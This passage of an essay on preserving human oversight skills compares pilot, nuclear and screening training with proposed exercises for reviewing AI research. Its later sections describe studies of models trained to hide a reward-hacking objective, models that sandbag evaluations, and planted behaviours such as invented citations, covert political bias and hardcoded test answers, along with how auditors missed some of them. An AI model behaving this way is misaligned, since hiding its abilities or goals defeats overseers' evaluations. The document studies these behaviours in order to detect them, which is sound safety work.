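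At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose. An airline instructor would instead use the debriefing to review the crew's decisions and explain what they should have done. Airline sessions also depend more on the instructor's judgement, and *Stirring the Pot* warns that instructors may disagree when rating the same performance. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest recording pilots' control stick movements, which would give them more objective feedback.

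### Skills of the hand and skills of the mind

The pilots in the NASA simulator mostly flew well by hand. They left their course only once in 48 arrival tasks flown without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Yet only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way. The pilots did worse with partial automation. When they climbed away from abandoned landings, steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases. With both off, they did so in only 2 of 32.

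The pilots had far more trouble navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Four read heights aloud from the chart but then failed to start descending to them. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these mistakes.

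When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines teach a few familiar failures rather than a general way of handling strange ones.

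These results alone don't establish that hand skills last and thinking skills fade, because none of the pilots had been practising with beacons, while 11 sometimes turned off the autopilot and steered by hand with the flight director on. There were also no earlier scores to show how well each pilot had once navigated. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer avoided both problems in an experiment published in 1971. They trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand skills that people had learned well survived, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner told Inside Science that hand skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas thinking skills require a person to stop and consider the situation.

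American rules for private flying fit this pattern. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but they may not fly by instruments after six months without practice.

Pilots might also keep their thinking skills in use by watching the automation closely. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the computer lose the ability to do its work. If so, supervisors of AI agents might keep some skill by working through each step as the agent takes it. But a tired pilot would daydream more and make more mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that attentive monitoring preserves skill.

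### Pilots who seldom land

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a clearer decline in manual flying skills. They had 126 randomly chosen pilots from a European airline fly a simulated approach to Munich without autopilot or flight director, in rain, gusts and low cloud. Long-haul pilots spend most of their working hours at cruising altitude and make few landings.

| Group | Pilots | Average career flight hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
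|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flight hours or years since flight school. The long-haul first officers averaged about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice the American minimum, so pilots can meet that minimum and still be out of practice.

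In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits for a licence test at some point in the approach, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Many of these pilots were probably also among the 126, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

The captains and first officers in the 2014 paper had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently did not make up for the captains' lack of landings. However, the captains' last two sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Some of the gap between the groups may come from this difference in simulator practice.

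The two groups also flew different simulated aircraft. Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots an A340, which is more than four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but no pilot flew both in the study. To separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type, an airline could give some A340 pilots extra landings for a few months and compare them with colleagues who kept their usual schedule. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend training manual skills specifically, or letting pilots move more often between long-haul and short-haul flights, which is a form of rotation.

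The Munich and NASA results conflict less than they first seem to, because the studies used different limits for course errors. In the NASA study, Casner and colleagues counted an error only when the instrument's needle reached the end of its scale, while the Munich test used the licence limit of one dot, usually about half as far. Pilots who seldom fly by hand may become less precise without becoming dangerous, whereas a navigation mistake can take them miles off course.

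Pilots may not notice that their flying has become rough. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres without automation. On a five-point scale on which 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80 per cent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and the pilots rated themselves higher than they performed. The study had no earlier scores, so it cannot show that they had got worse, but it is a good reason to test pilots and not rely only on their own ratings.

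### Training for the test

Pilots often know roughly which emergencies a check will include and when, so they can prepare for those and avoid showing other weaknesses. A pilot authorised to give FAA checks told the inspector general's auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to make fewer mistakes while being graded.

In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with abnormal events, such as a stall, both in the predictable form that airlines use for training and in less expected forms. Pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses varied much more when the same kind of event was unexpected. A good score on the predictable version was therefore weak evidence that a pilot could handle the emergency in other circumstances.

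Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in 2018. Ten pilots practised handling faults that made an aircraft hard to control, and knew what was coming. Another ten practised handling the same faults in a varied and less predictable way. The second group took longer to identify faults during practice, but did better when everyone faced a surprise problem that required the same knowledge. The experiment was small, and the pilots took the final test soon after practising, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. But it suggests that instructors who judge training by how smoothly it goes may choose the less useful kind.

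Predictable exercises are still useful. When an engine fails during take-off, pilots have seconds to respond and the correct actions are well known, so they need to practise those actions until they can do them almost without thinking. Repeating the same test also makes it easier to compare pilots with each other, or with their own performance a year earlier. An airline could keep fixed drills for emergencies like engine failure on take-off, and vary the failures that pilots have to diagnose before they can respond.

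### Whether simulator skill carries over to flight

Experiments on transfer usually measure how much flying time a simulator saves during training. Suppose trainees need 10 hours in an aircraft to learn a manoeuvre, or 7 hours if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator. Each simulator hour then saves (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6 hours of flying. In 1992 Robert Hays and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft generally did better than those who trained only in aircraft.

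This shows that people can learn to fly in a simulator, but not that a high score at a routine check predicts how the same pilot will handle an emergency in the air months later. Casner's and Haslbeck's teams also did their testing in simulators. An airline could compare pilots' check scores with data from their ordinary landings, but real stalls and instrument failures are too rare for such a comparison.

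Simulators may be least reliable in the situations that pilots can practise only in a simulator. Before the 2019 deadline, the FAA acknowledged that many simulators lacked the data needed to reproduce full stalls and upsets, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Pilots could learn the wrong recovery from a simulator that responded wrongly. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* addressed this by introducing technical standards for these manoeuvres. Even with better data, however, a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency, and pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

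Practice on ordinary flights avoids some of these problems, but airlines can discourage it by accident. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, describes a survey in which pilots said they avoided flying by hand so as not to trigger alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Most participants did not think simulator training was enough by itself. The report also mentions an analysis at one large airline, in which 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. Flight data can reveal weaknesses like this one, but pilots who expect trouble over an untidy approach will leave the autopilot on.

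## How nuclear plant operators are kept qualified

Nuclear plant operators, like airline pilots, mostly watch automatic systems, and many never face the emergencies they train for. American operators must show every year that they can handle an emergency, largely because a crew failed to handle the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Pressure was falling, yet a gauge showed the water level rising. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

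A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found serious faults in the training of Three Mile Island's operators. They had practised at the manufacturer's site in Virginia, on a simulator that could not show the water level rising while pressure fell. This had already happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake, though without serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to tell other plants, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

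According to the Federal Register (1994), a rule that took effect in May 1987 added training and tests on simulators to the programme that licensed operators must repeat. Plants now generally train their crews on copies of their own control rooms.

### What operators do to keep a licence

Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator's licence lasts six years and covers a single plant. Operators must complete a requalification programme that lasts at most 24 months and restarts as soon as it ends. They take a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Part 53, a separate set of rules on eCFR, has the same two-year limit for requalification examinations.

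Operators also have to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, which averages about four and a half hours a week. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Little goes wrong on most shifts, so this rule keeps operators familiar with the plant without giving them much practice at emergencies.

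The regulations list 27 operations and faults. Operators must go through 12 of them every year, including start-up, loss of cooling water and loss of electrical power, and the other 15, such as a failed nuclear instrument, every two years. They can use a simulator for whatever they don't do at the plant. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves.

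Senior operators get credit for directing these exercises, even if they never touch the controls. This makes sense in a control room, where directing others is their job. If a laboratory copied the rule, researchers who supervise AI agents could stay qualified by supervising them, which would do nothing about their loss of hands-on practice.

Plants normally write and run the tests themselves, though the NRC can give its own. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before the operator returns to licensed duties. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* adds stricter consequences for failing an NRC-run test. The operator must pass a retake to renew the licence, and after a third failure the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence and may also review the plant's whole training programme.

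These rules were current in early August 2026, shortly after the NRC proposed its broadest update to plant licensing in decades. They set no minimum number of training hours. Many American plants divide their operators into five or six crews and keep one in training at a time, so each operator would spend roughly a sixth to a fifth of their working time in training.

### How examiners build and grade a simulator test

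The NRC's examination standards, NUREG-1021, explain how to write a simulator scenario. The examiner starts with the plant in a realistic state, perhaps at low power with one pump out for repair, and varies this from test to test so that crews can't predict what is coming. The examiner then chooses a series of mostly related events. A small leak that slowly gets worse is more useful than a sudden pipe burst, because a burst leaves operators little to do but watch. But the same leak should not always lead to the same accident, or crews will learn to expect it.

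For each event in a scenario, the examiner writes down what triggers it, what the crew will see, what each person should do and when it ends. Someone then runs the scenario to make sure it works. In a requalification test, a scenario usually lasts 45 to 60 minutes and contains five to eight malfunctions, at least one of them after the crew has started its emergency procedures.

Two to five of the crew's actions are "critical tasks", which protect the plant or the public. Each needs a cue to act, feedback on whether the action is working, a possible way to succeed, and a measurable standard. An instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch is not measurable enough, because an operator who waited until pressure reached zero would still have followed it.

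Examiners are not allowed to use "understanding" as a standard for a critical task, because they cannot observe it directly. They are also not allowed to treat deciding how serious an emergency is as a critical task, because the crew gets no feedback on whether it decided correctly. They can test that decision in the written examination.

In requalification tests, examiners rate the crew from 1 to 3 on questions such as whether it noticed a worsening trend or took manual control of automatic equipment in time. They must link any score of 1 to a critical task. A crew fails if it scores 1 on two questions in the same area, such as diagnosis, or on a single question if its mistake endangered the plant or had serious consequences for public safety. A crew can pass when one member corrects another's mistake, so examiners also question individuals who performed poorly and pass or fail them separately.

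Operators can consult reference material during the written requalification examination, so examiners describe unfamiliar situations and ask operators to apply what they know. Once operators have rehearsed the answer to a question, it tests only their memory. The NRC therefore expects a plant to keep at least 350 questions for each of the examination's two sections, and to revise, review or replace at least 150 a year.

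Almost everyone passes the examination for a first licence. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) gives pass rates of 97.1 per cent overall and 99.7 per cent for the operating test between April 2022 and June 2024. Results for licensed operators who are retested may differ.

The high pass rates could mean that plants put forward only candidates who are ready, or that the tests are too easy. When NRC staff audited 14 operating tests, which would normally contain about a hundred critical tasks, they found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. One of the two required candidates to act before completing a procedure step that they could not complete without acting. The auditors also found time limits that nobody had justified.

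It is hard to tell how much requalification preserves operators' skill. The NRC linked only 6 of its 466 inspection findings in 2023 to training, but every American plant has to requalify its operators, so there are no crews without it for comparison.

### What this kind of training relies on

Judging from nuclear and aviation training rules, five conditions seem to make regular simulator testing workable. Nobody has tested which of them matter most.

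- A catalogue of known faults: instructors can choose from engine failures, stuck valves and other problems that they know can happen.
- A faithful simulator: it responds to people's actions much as the real aircraft or reactor would.
- Agreed correct responses: experts have settled what a crew should do, at least for the main emergencies.
- Quick feedback: pilots and operators usually see the effect of an action within seconds or minutes.
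- A licence that can be withdrawn: someone can stop people from working until they have retrained.

### Outage drills in software

Software operations meet some of these conditions. Google's reliability engineers practise with a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer describes an alarm, often from a real outage, and another says what she would check. The first tells her what she would see, and they continue until she finds the cause or runs out of ideas. They don't need a simulator because the first engineer knows the system well enough to describe how it would respond.

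Google also runs a large annual exercise called DiRT, in which teams disable real systems to test whether the services and the people responsible for them can cope. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its servers at random during working hours, although this tests the software's design more than the engineers' skill.

Written reports on past outages describe many faults, and engineers usually learn within minutes whether a repair has worked. Most outages have no single correct response, but everyone can see whether the service is running again. Engineers also don't need a licence. The drills suggest that a company can run useful exercises without fixed procedures or a regulator, though Google recommends them from experience rather than from measurements of how much skill they preserve.

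### Whether alignment research meets the conditions

A laboratory could start a catalogue of faults from results it has had to correct. It might include a grader that passes empty reports, a missing comparison, and a model trained on the data later used to test it. But the catalogue would contain only errors that someone caught, so it would omit the most important ones if Bowkis and colleagues are right that the errors remaining after training are those reviewers miss.

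Nuclear plants had a similar problem. After Three Mile Island, they rewrote their emergency procedures, among other changes, so that operators can respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they know which part has failed. A laboratory could adopt similar rules, such as having a reviewer read a sample of raw outputs whenever a method works much better than expected, whatever the cause. This would catch some unfamiliar errors, but not ones that produce plausible, unremarkable results.

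Research is easier to simulate faithfully than a reactor. A laboratory can give people the actual code, data and transcripts from an old project, and their mistakes will do no harm. But a project that took six weeks has to fit into an afternoon. NUREG-1021 lets examiners skip ahead in slow accidents. In one example, they skip more than 21 hours, tell the crew what has changed and then resume. Organisers of a research exercise could likewise run experiments in advance and hand over the results when someone asks for them. They would have to replace old projects often, because newer agents make different mistakes.

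Reviewers can agree on the correct response to some research errors. If fixing a bug changes a model's rate of false reports from 12 per cent to 25 per cent, nobody can reasonably defend the first figure. Reviewers agree much less about whether a set of results shows that a model is safe to release. The researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often disagreed even about which of two proposals was better. An exercise should therefore score people on errors whose effects the organisers can demonstrate. It could still ask for a wider judgement, as long as that part is discussed and not marked.

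Feedback in research is slow and sometimes never comes, so a supervisor's daily work may give her few chances to find out how often she is wrong. This is a reason to run exercises, because the organisers already know what went wrong and can tell her the same afternoon. However, the feedback covers only flaws that someone has already found.

Nobody licenses alignment researchers. A company could authorise certain staff to approve AI research and withdraw that authority from those who fail a test, much as Lin and colleagues propose for people who oversee AI work. But a company short of reviewers would have a reason to pass everyone. American nuclear plants also write most of their own requalification tests, but the NRC has to approve their programmes and can substitute its own examinations. An AI company would need a similar outside check. It would also need evidence that people who do well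 in the exercise catch more errors in real projects. Without that evidence, which doesn't exist yet, exercises are easier to justify as practice than as a condition of employment.

### An exercise for an alignment team

The following exercise is an untested illustration based on the earlier example of dishonest coding assistants. Suppose agents ran the study and reported that honesty training had cut false reports from 30 per cent to 12. A supervisor approved the result, and the laboratory later discovered that the grader was passing reports that left out failed tests.

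1. **Preparation.** The organisers restore the project's files as they were on the day of approval and remove any later comments. Two colleagues who don't know about the flaw try the exercise first. If neither can find it, the files may lack the necessary evidence.
2. **Briefing.** The reviewer learns what question the agents were studying and what decision depends on the answer. The organisers don't tell her whether the project has a flaw.
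3. **Review.** She works alone for three hours. She may search files and run existing programs, but no AI may read the code, analyse the data or help with her verdict. If she asks for another experiment, the organisers give her results that they prepared earlier.
4. **Verdict.** She accepts or rejects the 12 per cent, gives her evidence and estimates the correct figure.
5. **Debriefing.** She explains what she checked and why. The organisers then show her the flaw and the corrected results, and the original supervisor, if willing, describes how it got past them.

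The organisers could score her out of ten:

| What the reviewer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Reads at least 20 of the reports that the grader passed before giving a verdict | 2 |
| Rejects the 12 per cent | 2 |
| Discovers that the grader passes reports that omit failed tests | 4 |
| Puts the correct figure between 20 and 30 per cent | 2 |
| Claims a flaw that the organisers can show is not there | −1 each time |

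The points are arbitrary, but the organisers can justify the choice of 20 reports. In the example, about 15 per cent of the reports that the grader passed were misleading. A random sample of 20 has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.85^20) of including at least one of these, compared with 56 per cent for a sample of five. Twenty reports are enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it well. A reviewer who stopped there would get an estimate outside the 20 to 30 per cent range about one time in three, so the last two points give reviewers a reason to keep reading.

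About half of the projects in a series of these exercises should be sound, so that reviewers can't do well by rejecting everything. Someone who guessed would have a 50 per cent chance of giving the right verdict in one exercise, but only a 3.5 per cent chance (9/256) of giving at least seven right verdicts in eight. At one exercise a quarter, the laboratory would need two years to collect eight verdicts from each person, which is another reason not to withdraw anyone's authority after one poor result.

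Once staff have discussed a project in a debriefing, it is no longer a fair test for them, and they may tell their colleagues about it. A laboratory with few corrected results would soon run out of projects and have to introduce flaws deliberately.

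## Blind auditing games as practice

Researchers already plant flaws, though usually in AI models rather than in research projects. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease. Someone might train a model to flatter its users, and other researchers then test whether their methods can find or remove the flaw. In a blind auditing game, the team investigating the model doesn't know what the flaw is.

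An audit like this is a small piece of hands-on research. The auditors guess what might be wrong, design prompts or measurements to test the guess, read what the model writes and decide how much the evidence shows. But they don't have to choose a research question or check someone else's experiment, so staff who only played these games would get little practice at noticing a missing comparison in an agent's paper.

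### Anthropic's game with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues asked four teams to audit a language model that secretly tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and this model had learned about many of them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need any because it believed reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Marks and colleagues had also trained it not to reveal its objective.

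*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, whereas the fourth could only exchange messages with it. Successful methods included searching the training data, writing prompts that got the model to reveal what it normally hid, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

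Four teams are too few to show how much access mattered, since the fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Still, organisers who want to prepare participants for real audits should give them the same access they have at work. Someone who has learned to find flaws by searching training data may struggle to audit a model whose training data she can't see.

### A British game that the auditors lost

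A model "sandbags" when it hides its true abilities during a test. If it sandbags on tests of dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to see whether auditors could catch sandbagging models.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of about the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team held a key that restored each sandbagging model's full performance, so it could prove the answer afterwards.

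The two sides had already played a trial game with easier models. The blue team had 40 person-hours for that game and learned the results. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them further, then another 80 when it could train them. It got no feedback between these two stages. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

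| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, it said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19 per cent of the time (6/32), so the first-stage score doesn't prove that the team did worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues also think the team probably overstated its confidence. But a laboratory that trusted its verdict would have released a sandbagging model and held back three harmless ones.

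In the first stage, the blue team mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts, and the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. Measurements of the models' internal activity would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the team didn't trust them enough to use them much. In the second stage, the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and watched for a jump in their scores, which it saw in Cedar. It ran out of time before it could try this on Yew, or on Oak in the hacking test where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have cleared Yew and exposed Oak's sandbagging.

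So part of the failure came from how the team used its time and which evidence it trusted. People could plausibly get better at both by playing several games. The study can't show whether they do, because the final models were much harder to audit than the trial ones and only one member of the final blue team had played in the trial.

### A set of flawed models for AI auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because, unlike a human team, it can start each attempt with no memory of the last. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The four models for each behaviour differ in how they learned it and how they learned not to confess it. One model invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

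The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each flawed model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. It did so in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the most useful tool, which had a second model write many varied pieces of text for the flawed model to continue. Its average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent on the hardest group of models. No human teams took part, so these figures don't show whether people would have done better.

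The agents often failed even when they had a good clue. One of the flawed models becomes increasingly excitable during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described the rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed that its internal activity was related to the format of competitive programming problems, yet agents kept asking it general questions about puzzles and code. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating these.

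Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. People may have the same difficulty. An organiser could let an agent collect the transcripts and internal measurements, then have a researcher study them and propose explanations without AI help.

### Turning a test of methods into practice

The British game and AuditBench were built to compare ways of finding flaws, and neither measured whether people improve by playing repeatedly. Like simulator training, a game used for practice needs known faults and quick feedback. It also needs players who don't know the answer and a supply of new cases that get harder as the players improve.

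| What practice needs | British game | AuditBench, if people played it |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer | Yes | Yes, but the original model has quirks of its own that players might report |
| Players who don't know it | Yes, for one game | Only people who haven't read the published list |
| Feedback | After the trial and at the end | Organisers could give it at once |
| Graded difficulty | An easy game, then a hard one | Easier and harder versions, judged by how an AI agent did |
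| New cases | Ten models in all | 14 behaviours |

The published list of behaviours is a serious problem because a player who had read it could name any ten of the 14 and be right 71 per cent of the time under AuditBench's rules. Even a player who hadn't read it would probably recognise a behaviour the second time, including in a different version, so she would have at most 14 fresh games. A laboratory would therefore need its own secret cases. These should be easier to make because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their code for producing flawed models.

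The British game is also too long for regular use. The final took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 person-hours per model. A shorter version could give one person an afternoon with one model and ask only for their best explanation and the evidence for it. FAR.AI has built an interactive demonstration in which anyone can play the blue team, which might work as a first lesson.

After the British game, the two teams worked together on methods that the blue team hadn't tried. Players probably learn more from this kind of debriefing than from their score. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a method that works once people know the answer might not have worked before they knew it. A player who says afterwards that she would have found the flaw with one more test should have to show that the test works on a new model.

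### LIGO's false signal

Physicists have played a similar game with real equipment. LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny movements of suspended mirrors. Its staff can push the mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Biwer, Barker and colleagues explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) that this tests everything from the detector to the analysis. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), staff have planted thousands of these signals at scheduled times. They kept a small number secret from the analysts until the search was over.

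In September 2010 a small group sworn to secrecy planted a false gravitational-wave signal, like that of two dense objects spiralling into each other. The analysts called it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They knew that someone might have planted it. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, recounts that nearly everyone soon agreed that the signal was either real or planted, but that working out the details was harder. The collaboration put an enormous amount of time and effort into analysing the signal and writing up the result. In March 2011 the organisers told everyone that the signal was false.

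In the exercise, the collaboration rehearsed a whole discovery, including writing the paper, while its members still thought the signal might be real. Alignment teams rarely practice responding to a serious finding, such as evidence that a model is sandbagging, and a blind exercise could show how long a team takes to reach a verdict and who disagrees. The work involved also grows quickly if everyone treats a false alarm as a possible discovery for six months.

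The organisers also made a mistake by creating the signal with slightly out-of-date software, which caused some of the puzzles in the analysis. Similarly, if a tool for planting bugs leaves odd formatting in the code, reviewers may spend hours on the formatting, or learn to look for it instead of for bugs.

LIGO also had a way to stop analysts from assuming that there must be something to find. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier search in which the number of secret signals could be zero, and the analysts didn't know whether it was. The exercises didn't measure whether analysts got better at their work, so LIGO is a precedent for running such exercises more than evidence that they preserve skill.

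### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security staff get far more of this practice. Real bombs and guns are very rare in hand luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added image. Under European rules, screeners who miss too many projected threats need extra training.

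Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items on average. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on projected threats had about an 85 per cent chance of catching a real one.

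So planted threats can measure a skill that matters outside the exercise, which nobody has yet shown for blind auditing games. But the airport needed a lot of them. Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck, and it took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of cases, k, if r is the reliability of a single case:

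reliability of k cases = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.7 for 100 cases implies that r, the reliability of a single case, is about 0.023. Eight cases would then have a reliability of only 0.16. Eight audits should do better, because an afternoon's audit reveals much more about a person than a glance at one bag. Still, a laboratory would be unwise to rank its researchers by the results of a few games. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, and at this airport reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projected threats.

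The screeners' average score on projected threats rose over the four years. Practice may explain the rise, but the airport may also have hired better people or trained them more, and the screeners may have come to recognise the pictures. The average screener saw about 690 projected threats a year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Each object was shown from four angles, so there were at most about 500 different objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, but screeners must still have seen many objects repeatedly.

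### Alertness and skill

Projected threats also address lapses in attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated luggage in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 per cent of bags contained a target as when half did. Similarly, a researcher who has approved 200 sound results in a row may read the next one less carefully, even if her skills are intact. Planted errors would give her a reason to keep checking carefully.

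*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students who searched screens full of letters for a rare target. Students found more of the rare targets on the ordinary screens, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added screens that always contained the target and told them afterwards where it was. In an experiment with two kinds of target, the share found rose from 68 to about 76 per cent. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback.

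This remedy has worked less well elsewhere. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra cases among scans was no better at catching cancers than having two people check each scan. A laboratory that wants only to catch more errors might therefore do as well to assign a second reviewer, though that reviewer could grow inattentive too.

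The most worrying result for alignment research comes from an experiment in which students searched for the letters T and O. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared more often. Searching for letters is much simpler than auditing a model, but reviewers who practise on a few familiar flaws may likewise learn to look mainly for those. Organisers should therefore keep adding new kinds of flaw, even if scores fall.

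### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Screeners find many projected threats unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put them. Screeners judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it had placed the threat in a bag. Planted research errors might also be more convincing in a large, untidy project than in a short script written for the exercise.

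Model organisms have the same weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a specific flaw into a model changes a small part of its internal workings, which auditors may detect more easily than a flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, would be easier or harder to detect if the model had chosen to do it rather than been trained to. Such a model might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning, or it might resist attempts to expose it.

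Real flaws that auditors have found in released models could make better cases than planted ones, but they would be hard to keep secret, and nobody can be sure that such a model has no other flaws. Organisers could use both. If people do well on planted flaws and badly on real ones, they have probably learned to recognise signs of planting.

Players usually know that they are in a game, too. The British organisers included harmless models, so suspecting every model would produce false alarms, but the blue team still knew that somebody was trying to fool it. Planting errors in agents' everyday research would test people when they weren't expecting it, as airports do with baggage screeners. But a false result could then influence a real decision about safety. LIGO's published data mark the seconds in which staff planted a signal, so that other researchers can exclude them. A laboratory would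 need a similar record, held by someone who could stop a decision that relied on a planted result.

### Playing with agents or without them

Organisers have to decide whether players may use AI agents, which can now find some planted flaws. The AuditBench agent reliably detected behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery. Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that people were still better than agents at detecting flaws, but models have improved so much since then that this may no longer be true.

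In real audits, people will use whatever agents they have. The British blue team already had language models summarise and compare transcripts. Playing the game with agents would teach people which jobs to hand over and how to notice when an agent is following up a false confession. In a game without agents, players can still run ordinary programs and talk to the model they are auditing, but no AI may write the prompts, read the transcripts or suggest explanations. This gives players more practice at the skills they are likely to lose. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams that checked papers with AI help found fewer serious errors than teams without it, so practice with agents may not be a good substitute for practice without them.

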